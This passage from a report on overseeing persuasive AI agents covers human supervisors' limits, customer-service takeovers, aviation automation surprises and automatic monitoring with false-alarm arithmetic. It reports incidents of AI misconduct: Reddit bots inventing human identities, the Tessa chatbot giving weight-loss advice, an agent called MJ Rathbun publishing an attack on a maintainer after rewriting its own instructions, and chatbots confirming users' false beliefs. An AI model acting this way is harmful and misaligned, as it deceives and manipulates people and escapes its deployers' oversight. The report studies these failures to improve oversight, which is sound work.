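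Participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases, and on average they were almost as confident as when they had succeeded. A manager will therefore learn very little by asking operators whether they are catching defects. Time spent was a better sign, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

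Careful checking therefore reduces the number of conversations an operator can handle. In the earlier example, doubling the interaction time from 4 minutes to 8 cuts the fan-out from 6 to 3.5, as a 4-minute wait does. A deployer can't assume that an operator will handle as many conversations as quick glances allow and still detect problems at the rate of someone who reads carefully.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one that had failed the checks, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and overall, participants were no more likely to fix hidden defects after a visible failure than before one. Programming skill mattered more, with advanced programmers fixing 57 per cent of hidden defects and beginners 17 per cent. Experience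 with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this carries over to conversation, a campaign should choose supervisors who know election rules and the candidate's record over those who know only the software.

Displays that point operators towards the parts that matter may help them find errors faster without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested such a display with an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The display, designed after two studies of how people checked the agent's work, set out the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said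 that the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way. A chat supervisor could similarly approve a reply that gives the wrong election date because it is polite and on topic.

Professionals take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct, because reading all of it was difficult and they had other work to do. An operator whose software flags a few conversations in a long list has a similar reason to assume that the rest are fine.

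Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. They say agents produce more material than anyone can read and ask for permission so often that people start approving requests without paying attention. People also get less practice in judging the work themselves. The argument fits the experiments on attention, but the claim of lasting skill loss rests largely on studies of people who use AI for their own writing, coding or decisions. A hired supervisor who doesn't depend on the agent for their own work might lose less skill. Nobody has yet followed the supervisors of a persuasive agent through a whole campaign to find out.

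Mitchell and colleagues also want to keep the overseer. They want developers to build in pauses at important points and to help people catch up on the situation after a break. They want organisations that use agents to rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their subject knowledge fresh. A campaign could keep its supervisors' knowledge fresh by having them answer some voters themselves. These measures make the operator more useful, but the staff time they take makes live supervision more expensive.

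### Taking over a conversation

Noticing a problem helps little unless the operator can repair the conversation. The best evidence on this comes from an August 2024 experiment at Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. The company randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an agent built on a large language model as it answered customers, and the rest worked without it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the experiment, which covered 680,676 chats.

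The agent handled only standard problems, which made up less than a tenth of all chats. Its supervisors could watch it work and choose to take over. Monitoring software also passed a chat to the supervisor if the problem was beyond the agent or the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. The supervisors still answered the more difficult chats themselves, and workers in the experiment had about three chats open at a time. This is close to the example's fan-out of 3.5, but they were answering most of those chats from start to finish, so the number doesn't show how many of the agent's chats one person could have watched.

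Overall, the supervising workers' chats were about 3 per cent shorter than they would otherwise have been, with no clear change in ratings or in how often customers came back with the same problem. But on the standard problems, where customers dealt with the agent, chats became about 15 per cent shorter and ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. On the harder problems, which people still handled alone, ratings rose by 0.09.

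Wang and colleagues then took the 11,069 chats that the agent had started and matched each one with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled from beginning to end.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Length | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
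| Software escalated an upset customer | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Supervisor took over unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

(Wang and colleagues estimated the lengths on a logarithmic scale and read the results directly as percentages, which exaggerates some changes and understates others. They report a fall of 64.6 per cent where nobody took over, for instance. The lengths here are converted.)

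Takeovers worked well for technical problems. Customers whose question was too hard for the agent waited longer, but were about as satisfied as those who dealt with a human from the start. Takeovers helped much less once a customer was upset. The chat took 50% longer, the rating was nearly a point lower, and the customer was more likely to need help again.

Wang and colleagues think that lateness was an important reason. The software tended to flag upset customers towards the end of a chat. It flagged technical problems much earlier, and supervisors who stepped in on their own initiative also did so earlier. Workers also put less effort into the late takeovers, sending an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10 for technical problems, and doing less to ask for information and offer solutions. They showed about as much empathy as in other takeovers. The difference in effort is modest, roughly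 one message in ten, so the lateness itself may have done more harm.

These comparisons are weaker than the randomised ones. The chats in the second row of the table are there because the customer became upset, while the matched chats include many customers who never did, so some of the difference in ratings would exist even if the takeovers had been perfect. Supervisors who stepped in unprompted may also have picked the chats that were easiest to save. Nobody randomised the timing of the takeovers, and only about one customer in six left a rating. Early intervention probably helps, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

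The table also shows that software alarms prompted 81 per cent of the 7,195 human takeovers of the agent's chats. Supervisors could look into any chat, but they mostly responded to alarms. This may have been a sensible use of their time, but it means that a live operator's protection depends largely on automatic monitoring, and a fault the software misses is likely to get past the person too.

Something like this seems to have happened in the one-third of chats that nobody took over. Customers rated these chats 0.86 points lower than similar human chats, although the customers were no more likely to return with the same problem. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's manner rather than to poor solutions. In customer service, that may be acceptable in exchange for speed. It is more troubling that neither the software nor the supervisor intervened when so many people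 were less happy with the conversation.

Supervisors may have watched the agent's chats less because they were concentrating on their own. Wang and colleagues found that supervisors switched away from their own, harder chats less often than other workers did, which would also explain why customers in those chats gave higher ratings. Pay may also have contributed. Workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled themselves, but for standard problems the company paid by the number of chats, whether the agent or the worker had resolved them, so workers had little financial reason to rescue a chat early.

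The experiment also had no group of customers who dealt with the agent without a supervisor, which is the comparison that matters most for unattended deployment. Alibaba's workers clearly finished many chats that the agent could not, but it is unknown how much worse the customers would have fared if the agent had just apologised and given them a telephone number.

Operators of a persuasive agent would probably get fewer chances to make the kind of takeover that went well on Taobao. A customer whose refund has not arrived keeps asking, which the software can detect, but a misled voter has no reason to ask again. Even when an operator does take over, the voter has already read what the agent said, and a correction helps only if the voter is still there to read it.

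### When the operator wants the same thing as the agent

Even an attentive operator with plenty of time protects people only from what the operator is willing to stop. For example, between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The researchers did not tell the people they argued with that the accounts were AI, and they contacted the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended.

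*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release and describes how the researchers produced them. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model judged them in a tournament, and the winner appeared on the forum after a random delay. For some replies, software had first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

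It is unconfirmed whether a person read every comment before it was posted, and this description of the process does not mention such a step. The accounts together posted about 13 comments a day, so one person spending 4 minutes on each could have read them all in under an hour. The researchers were already delaying the comments, so the limits on capacity and speed that make it hard to supervise thousands of text conversations barely applied.

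A reviewer would have seen the agents pretending to be people. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the agent claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or an experience, in 43 per cent of the comments. Almost 65 per cent appealed to first-hand experience that the agent could not have had. In one comment, the agent said it worked in tech and talked about construction workers it had met. Users were particularly angry about agents that claimed professional authority or a personal trauma. The percentages are approximate because an AI model labelled the comments, though Jaidka and Ahmed checked the identity labels on a sample of 100 comments and found no systematic errors.

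Catching these claims would have required no fact-checking, because anyone who knew that a machine had written the comment also knew that it had never had a job or met a construction worker. Either a reviewer accepted the comments or there was no reviewer, in which case adding one with the same instructions as the agents would probably not have changed much.

Failures of review differ from failures of purpose. Review fails when the reviewer lets through something the deployer wanted to keep out. If the researchers had wanted only accurate statistics and an agent had invented one, a more careful reader or a slower pace might have solved the problem. The false identities were a failure of purpose. The researchers had told at least some of the agents to disregard the ethical implications of what they wrote, and they were testing how well the agents could persuade, so an invented trauma counsellor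 with a convincing story counted as a success.

The experiment also lacked users' consent. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI accounts, and its users had not agreed to take part in an experiment or to let software build a profile of them. Reviewing individual comments could not have fixed this, because even with every falsehood and fake biography removed, people would still have been talking to a machine without knowing it. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning.

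Campaigns that text voters usually have a less deceptive aim, and some tell people that they are talking to an AI. But their operators also work for the side that wants to persuade. An operator will stop an agent that gives out the wrong polling place, because the mistake hurts the campaign as well as the voter. That operator, and any second one the campaign hired, would have much less reason to interrupt an agent that speaks more warmly about its own candidate than about the opponent, or that keeps pressing someone who is lonely and enjoys the company.

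## Why do automated systems surprise the people responsible for them?

A deployer who leaves a persuasive agent unattended expects it to keep behaving as it did in testing. Airlines had a similar expectation in the 1980s, when they began flying aircraft whose computers could follow a programmed route from takeoff to landing. The computers rarely broke down, but they regularly puzzled the pilots. Researchers call it an automation surprise when an automated system does something its supervisors did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Pilots are trained, sit at the controls and have strong reason to pay attention. If a hidden change in the system can surprise them, it will probably surprise a campaign manager who isn't watching.

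### What pilots failed to predict

In the late 1980s Earl Wiener surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757. About 55 per cent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. To find out why, Sarter and Woods (*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, 1993) sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, asking them to describe specific incidents. Only 135 replied, and pilots with an incident to describe were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of the kinds of surprise than of how common they are.

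The largest group of problems concerned the software that manages climbs and descents. In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew never updated the altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. The crew eventually started the descent themselves, and the computer then took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path.

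Another 54 reports came from pilots whose entries the computer had rejected. The airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, and an entry that worked in one could fail in another. The message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the right format, and some missed an assigned altitude while trying.

Sarter and Woods then gave 20 pilots an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it. Most managed the routine tasks without difficulty, but unusual events were much harder.

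| What the pilots had to do | How the 20 pilots did |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 left out disconnecting the automatic throttle, which would have pushed the power back up |
| Cancel an automatic approach to avoid other traffic | 3 knew all three ways to do it, and 7 knew none |
| Say what the software does if the climb is too steep | 11 did not know |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |

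During the final descent, Sarter and Woods also cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft to the runway. The guidance symbols vanished from the pilots' display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice. People are bad at noticing when something disappears. Afterwards one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots could go for years without discovering such a gap in their knowledge, because they relied on a few familiar methods and rarely faced the situations that would have exposed it.

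### Mode errors and changes nobody commanded

A system has modes when the same input produces different behaviour depending on the system's state. On one airliner that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots entered either a vertical speed or a descent angle on the same display, depending on the mode. A descent of 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, 2.5 degrees is only about 620 feet a minute, so the aircraft could descend about four times as fast as the pilot intended. A pilot who does what would be right in one mode while the system is in another has made a mode error.

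Mode errors also happen with word processors, but a word processor waits for the user to type something. Cockpit software can change mode by itself, either because the aircraft has reached a target or to prevent something unsafe. For example, if a pilot sets too steep a climb and the speed falls too far, the software abandons the chosen rate of climb to keep the aircraft from slowing further. Pilots in the survey described 28 such surprises.

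Sometimes a pilot causes the change without knowing it. In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. As Sarter and Woods reconstruct it, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Because the aircraft was so close to that target, the selection also switched on "open descent", a mode that put the engines at idle and ignored the altitude limits the crew had programmed. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to prevent the crash.

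Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude that automated systems are most likely to surprise people when three conditions combine: the system acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

That combination is hard to supervise because the system can do a lot between instructions, and the supervisor learns about it only from the results. Crews usually discovered a misunderstanding when the aircraft flew past its descent point, rather than from the displays. Automation can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. If ice forms on one wing, the autopilot may hold the aircraft steady until it no longer can, leaving an unprepared crew with an aircraft already difficult to fly.

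The information was often available somewhere in the cockpit, but Woods and Sarter distinguish between information being available and a busy person being able to find and understand it in time. The current mode appeared as a small label, and one pilot said "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it." Telling pilots to look harder generally didn't work.

### How often surprises happen

Laboratory studies like these show that surprises can happen, but not how often they happen on ordinary flights. *Automation surprise* (De Boer and Hurts, 2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10 per cent of the surprises put the aircraft in an undesired state, and each pilot could expect one serious enough to report every one to three years. The typical pilot in the sample made 28 flights a month, so the rate was very roughly one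 surprise per hundred flights.

De Boer and Dekker, in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to study how pilots became aware of surprises. Of the pilots who answered, 89 per cent had noticed their most recent surprise themselves, and an alerting system had warned only 7 per cent. Most also said the surprise had not changed their trust in the automation. But pilots can report only the surprises that somebody noticed, so the survey may overstate how well they notice them.

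Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, studied incident reports that American airline crews filed in 2012 and found 234 surprises. In 64 per cent of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially without the crew noticing. When an aircraft strayed off course, air traffic controllers noticed before the pilots did in 63 per cent of cases. This shows how much even an attentive crew depends on someone outside the aircraft who can see where it is going. The reported surprises were probably more serious than the everyday ones in the Dutch survey, since crews had bothered to report them.

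Pilots' own actions set off 66 per cent of the 213 surprises that Trippe and Mauro could classify. In about half of those cases, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. They changed one thing for a good reason, and the software did something else as well.

### The same problem in a conversation

A persuasive agent has no "open descent" mode like an aircraft's autopilot, but it can still answer the same question differently next week, even if the deployer has done nothing to cause the change.

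Model updates are the clearest example. Most deployers rent their language model from another company, which can replace it with a newer version. The new version can be less accurate even if it has the same name, as happened with GPT-4o. A campaign's agent will then accept its old instructions but follow them differently, without displaying an error like the "Invalid Entry" message at the airline with three versions of its software. A faulty update can affect many deployers at once.

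Editing an agent's instructions can change how it handles subjects the edit didn't mention. If a staffer adds a line telling the agent to be more confident about the candidate's tax plan, it may also become more confident about polling places. An edit can also have no effect. In the simulator, five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target and forgot to switch on the mode that would act on it. Sarter and Woods suggest they were treating the computer like a colleague, who would have understood what they wanted. A campaign makes the same mistake if it saves the corrected voting hours in a folder the agent never reads.

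Some agents also keep notes from one conversation to the next, as Subtext's does in its voter files. If an agent records a voter's sarcastic remark as a real opinion and reads the file before it replies, the mistake can affect every later conversation with that voter. Nobody at the campaign wrote the note or decided that the agent should act on it.

A long conversation can change an agent's behaviour even if the software and files stay the same. After two hours, far more of the material the agent draws on for each reply comes from the voter than from the campaign. The models in Lin's experiments became more accurate as they went on, so the change isn't always for the worse. But a deployer who has tested only short exchanges, like the ones in those experiments, doesn't know how the agent will behave by the end of a long one.

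Circumstances can change without the agent being updated. Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, warn of automation that acts correctly for the situation it was set up for when the real situation is different. For example, if a judge keeps the polls open two extra hours, an agent with yesterday's information will keep telling people they are too late to vote.

Woods has since applied the cockpit research to AI agents. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) describes a review by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. The review found that changes in the setup of cockpit automation can still be hidden from crews or poorly communicated to them. The aviation industry takes safety very seriously, yet it has not solved this problem after more than thirty years of attention.

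The comparison with aircraft is limited because a language model has no list of modes. Engineers can write down every mode of a 737 and every way of getting from one to another, so pilots can study the list and a display can show which mode is active. A language model's behaviour can change a little or a lot, on every subject or only on immigration, without crossing any line that an engineer could label. A display therefore cannot show the supervisor which mode the model is in.

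A persuasive agent also has no crew. Airlines train pilots on a particular aircraft and test them before they carry passengers, while the person responsible for a campaign's agent may be a volunteer whose only preparation was reading the vendor's guide. A controller can check an aircraft's height and course on a screen, but nobody tracks whether a conversation has strayed from its purpose. Aviation therefore gives good reason to expect surprises from unattended agents, but fewer ready-made ways to prevent them.

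### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website until 2023. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St. Louis and her colleagues had designed it to take people through a programme on body image. It counts as a benevolent persuasive agent because its purpose was to change how people thought about their bodies. Experts had written its replies in advance. In a randomised trial with 700 women, Tessa reduced concerns about weight and shape.

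Cass, the company that ran the software, upgraded it in 2022 and added a generative AI question-and-answer feature, so Tessa could give answers that no expert had written or read. Tessa kept its name and purpose, but the trial had tested the version before the upgrade.

NEDA and Cass disagree about what NEDA knew of this change. Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, told NPR in June 2023 that the change was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, who ran NEDA, said that nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would not have approved it. Both could be sincere if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody at NEDA understood what this one would do.

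NEDA had received at least one warning. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating disorders organisation, supplied screenshots in which Tessa advised choosing fruit over "unhealthy" snacks. The chatbot soon stopped using that wording. Rauws said it had come from the scripted replies and not from generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had never written it. Even after a complaint, the people involved couldn't agree on which part of the system had produced the words. Rauws also described a second complaint, early in 2023, about an answer that the new feature had generated. He said NEDA had notified Cass, but Thompson did not know which incident he meant.

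In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa. It gave her weight-loss advice, including a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories, which is dangerous for many of the people NEDA exists to help. Maxwell described the conversation on Instagram. A NEDA official publicly called her claim a lie, then withdrew the comment after seeing screenshots. The charity took Tessa offline the next day, while it was also closing its helpline staffed by people.

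The official's denial makes sense for someone who believed that Tessa could only repeat scripted text. Like the pilots who didn't know that the throttle would push the power back up, NEDA had an outdated understanding of its system, and nothing in ordinary use had corrected it. The generative feature was in place for at least five months before Maxwell tried it. How many people received similar advice in that time is unclear. Maxwell noticed the problem because she knew the subject and was looking for problems, but someone in the middle of an eating disorder might have welcomed the advice.

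### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, one anonymous person was running an AI agent under the name "MJ Rathbun" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent used OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate a computer and pursue a task by itself. The agent proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

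In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, one of a series of posts about the incident, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions and that he had set this task aside for beginners. The deployer had released the agent to write code, so it wasn't a persuasive agent as defined here, but it became one in practice when it tried to shame a volunteer into accepting its work. It had some success with onlookers, since about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took its side.

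OpenClaw agents get much of their character from a file called SOUL.md. The default instructions are to be helpful, to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking. The file also includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." Both the deployer and the agent can edit it while the agent is running, so the agent may have written some of its current instructions itself.

Before the deployer came forward, Shambaugh could only guess at the cause. A person might have ordered the attack or told the agent to retaliate when crossed. Or the agent, being resourceful and opinionated, might have treated the rejection as an attack on its identity and written an angry post. Shambaugh considered the difference unimportant to the people such an agent harms. But it matters to a deployer, because a person who ordered the attack would have learned nothing from a notice that the agent's instructions had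 changed.

The deployer came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that they described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. They had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

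By this time the agent's instructions included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The deployer said they couldn't tell which model had added or changed some of this wording. They suspected that the file had drifted after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They faced the pilots' question, "How did I get into this mode?", but had kept no record that could answer it. Their explanation is unconfirmed, and it suits them to blame drift. But even if they wrote every line themselves, the agent's instructions could change at any hour, the models behind it kept changing, and the deployer apparently had no history of either.

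The agent also worked for longer than any one person could without a break. Shambaugh later worked out from its GitHub activity that it had been active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack about eight hours in. The deployer said they had not reviewed the post beforehand. They had isolated the agent on a virtual machine to protect their personal data, but this didn't protect Shambaugh because the agent could still publish.

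The post went up on 11 February. In a later post, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Shambaugh notes that the deployer kept the agent running for another six days and did not explain why. Surprise could account for the first hours but not easily for the rest, when news sites were covering the attack and Shambaugh was publicly asking the owner to come forward.

Neither deployer found the problem through its own checks. Maxwell had to test Tessa herself, and Shambaugh learned what MJ Rathbun was doing because he was its target. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, have radar and are responsible for warning the crew.

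### Telling the deployer about changes

A deployer who can't watch an agent must at least be told when its state changes. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, says that an automated system should keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output, and should report failures. Woods and Sarter add that displays should draw attention to transitions and show what will happen next, because a label that shows only the current state is easy to miss.

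A language model has no modes to report, so a notice has to cover anything that could change its behaviour. Most of these things are easy to record. For example, software can compare an instruction file with the previous day's copy in a fraction of a second.

| Change | What the deployer could receive | What the notice would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Advance warning from the supplier | Whether the answers on this campaign's subjects are different |
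| Edited instructions | The old and new text side by side, and who or what made the edit | Side effects on other subjects |
| Accumulated memory | A list of what the agent has added | How the notes will affect a particular reply |
| Long conversation | An alert when it outlasts any conversation the deployer has tested | Changes that happen sooner |

The main weakness is in the last column. A deployer may learn from a notice only that something has changed, and then have to find out whether it matters by repeating the original tests or reading some conversations. That is still much better than not knowing there is anything to test.

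The dispute over Tessa shows why the form of the notice matters too. If Rauws is right about the contract, the information was available to NEDA but easy to miss, like a small label in a cockpit. NEDA needed a message, before the change took effect, saying that Tessa would start writing its own answers. The message also had to reach somebody who knew why that was dangerous and could refuse. Sending a notice for every trivial change would defeat the purpose, since Woods and Sarter found that systems that interrupt too often are also a problem.

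Warning the deployer in time would have been harder with MJ Rathbun. If the agent had rewritten its instructions on Tuesday night and sent its deployer a message, the deployer might well have read it on Wednesday morning, after the attack was online. A deployer could prevent this by forbidding the agent to edit its own instructions, or by requiring a person to accept each edit before it takes effect. Sarter and Woods considered a similar rule for the cockpit, with no input taking effect until everyone involved, human and machine, had agreed to it. They worried that it would create more work than the automation saved. The rule would create much less work for a persuasive agent, because a campaign might change its model or instructions a few times a month, while an aircraft changes mode many times in a flight. The rule can't cover a long conversation, in which every message from the voter changes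 the information the agent is working from.

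## What can automatic monitoring catch, and how quickly?

A deployer who is notified that an agent's model or instructions have changed still needs the agent's conversations examined to find out whether it is now harming anyone. In an unattended deployment, software has to do this. It can check each message before the agent sends it, follow a whole conversation, or collect statistics from many conversations.

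### Messages, conversations and totals

A message check briefly holds a reply while software inspects it. The software may be a set of fixed rules, a classifier (which labels text harmful or harmless) or a second language model. Convos advertises answers within 30 seconds, which leaves enough time for any of these. If the check catches a bad message, nobody receives it, so there is no exposure window.

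Automatic monitoring works best for harms that fit inside one message, such as a threat or a claim to be human. It can also catch a wrong polling place, but only if it has a correct list to compare with. If a campaign has loaded the polling places from the last election and the checker uses the same file, it will approve the outdated answers, so the checker's list has to come from a separate source, such as the county election office. Harms that build up over several messages are harder to catch. For example, a message urging someone to reconsider their vote is harmless once but can become pressure by the ninth time.

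A conversation check rereads the exchange as it grows, so it can detect the ninth repetition or a voter who has tried twice to leave. By then the person has already been through most of the exchange, and a late alarm may do little good, as with the upset customers at Taobao. These checks usually cover one conversation at a time, so they treat someone who comes back every night as a new person each time unless the deployer links the records.

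Statistics from many conversations can reveal problems that no single transcript would. A deployer can track the share of claims that a fact-checking model rates as false, the number of complaints, how many people leave or opt out, and how long conversations last. These measures should show when a model update makes the agent slightly less accurate on every subject. Software should also be able to detect an agent that speaks more warmly about its own candidate, by comparing thousands of answers about each candidate. But these statistics can't protect a particular person, and one terrible conversation in 30,000 barely changes an average.

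| Harm | Message check | Conversation check | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong polling place | Yes, with an independent list | Yes, but later | If many people ask |
| Claim to be human | Yes | Yes, but later | As a rate |
| Repeated pressure on one person | Rarely | Yes | Only if common |
| Warmer treatment of one candidate | Rarely | If both candidates come up | Yes |
| Dependence that grows over weeks | No | Only with linked records | Only if common |
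| Slight loss of accuracy | No | No | Yes |
| Typical time to an alarm | Seconds | Minutes to hours | Hours to weeks |

The false-claim rate is the most useful of the four totals because it doesn't depend on the voter noticing anything. A sudden rise in complaints is worth investigating, but a low complaint rate is little reassurance because misled people rarely complain. The other two totals are hard to interpret, since people leave when they are annoyed but also when they have their answer, and a long conversation may involve an interested voter or a lonely one.

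Mitchell and colleagues doubt that reviewing outputs is enough at any level. They argue that AI systems make errors in patterns that such reviews miss, so people need to supervise agents as they work. A persuasive agent's work consists mostly of its messages, so this objection is weaker for it than for an agent that edits files, but it still applies to anything a check's designers didn't anticipate.

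### Why most alarms are false

Serious harm is probably rare, which makes it hard to detect. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. For 30,000 conversations, the top of Vector Political's range by mid-July, the arithmetic is:

Harmful conversations: 30,000 × 0.001 = 30

True alarms: 30 × 0.95 = 28.5

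False alarms: 29,970 × 0.01 = about 300

Only about 9 per cent of the classifier's alarms are real, even though it sounds very accurate. It also misses one or two harmful conversations.

The monitor would still be very useful. A flagged conversation is about 87 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. At 4 minutes each, one person could read all 328 flagged conversations in 22 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for the full 30,000. But in an unattended deployment, a person reads them only after the conversations have ended. Software that reacts immediately has to treat 300 harmless conversations as dangerous, so a mild response to each alarm is much easier to justify than a drastic one.

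Checking every message makes a false alarm more likely in any given conversation. If a check wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages, and its mistakes are independent, a harmless conversation with 10 replies has almost a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With 100 replies, the chance is 63 per cent. A false alarm about a draft does little harm, because the agent can write another one while the voter waits a few more seconds.

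Designers can reduce false alarms by making the classifier flag only the clearest cases, but it will then usually miss more harmful conversations. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the classifier in the example would produce 30 false alarms instead of 300. If it then caught only 60 per cent of harmful conversations, 12 people would get no protection from it.

### What classifiers found in Claude conversations

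The assumption of 1 in 1,000 is fairly close to what researchers have measured in a general-purpose chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values.

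The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, which appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). The severe forms of the other two problems were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable person, such as someone in an acute crisis.

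These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the researchers found signs that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent they found signs that someone had acted against their own values. They consider both figures lower bounds, because a person who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to mention it.

The rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about society and culture, which presumably include much of the political talk. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development. Claude had no instructions to persuade anyone, and its users had chosen to talk to it, so the rates for a persuasive agent could be quite different.

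The monitoring worked in two stages. A small, fast model first removed conversations that looked irrelevant, and a larger one rated the potential for problems in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In validation tests, the small model kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe problems and wrongly removed the others. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard for an alarm, because a model could rate every severe case as moderate and still meet it.

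The larger model rated only 0.076 per cent of all conversations as severe for reality distortion, so false alarms can't have exceeded that share. They were therefore at least 13 times rarer than the 1 per cent in the example, but it isn't clear how many severe cases the model missed. Sharma and colleagues describe their estimates as broad rather than precise.

Checking facts would have caught few of these problems, because Claude rarely made things up. It most often distorted reality by enthusiastically agreeing with what the user already believed, or by making precise claims about things nobody could know, such as another person's hidden feelings. In most of these cases the potential for harm grew during the conversation as the user built on each confirmation, which is a good reason to check whole conversations. The potential for harm more often stayed the same throughout when people handed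 over their moral judgements or decisions.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which someone had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only where people seemed to regret acting on Claude's advice or adopting its moral judgements. Users chose whether to give a rating, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. Even so, satisfaction scores seem to be no better than complaints as a guide to this kind of harm.

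General quality scores may not help much either, so a monitor probably has to target the particular harm. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering replies. They then had a preference model, which scores answers and was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones, choose the best of up to 32 replies to each prompt. Giving the model more replies to choose from did not reduce the share of disempowering answers or substantially increase it.

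Monitoring vulnerability could be more practical than monitoring harm. Signs of actual harm became more common as user vulnerability increased, and severe vulnerability was about four times as common as severe reality distortion. At a rate of 1 in 300, about one in four of the example classifier's alarms would be correct, instead of one in twelve. Campaigns text people who didn't ask to hear from them, so the rate of vulnerability among their recipients is worth measuring.

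### Noticing that an agent has become worse

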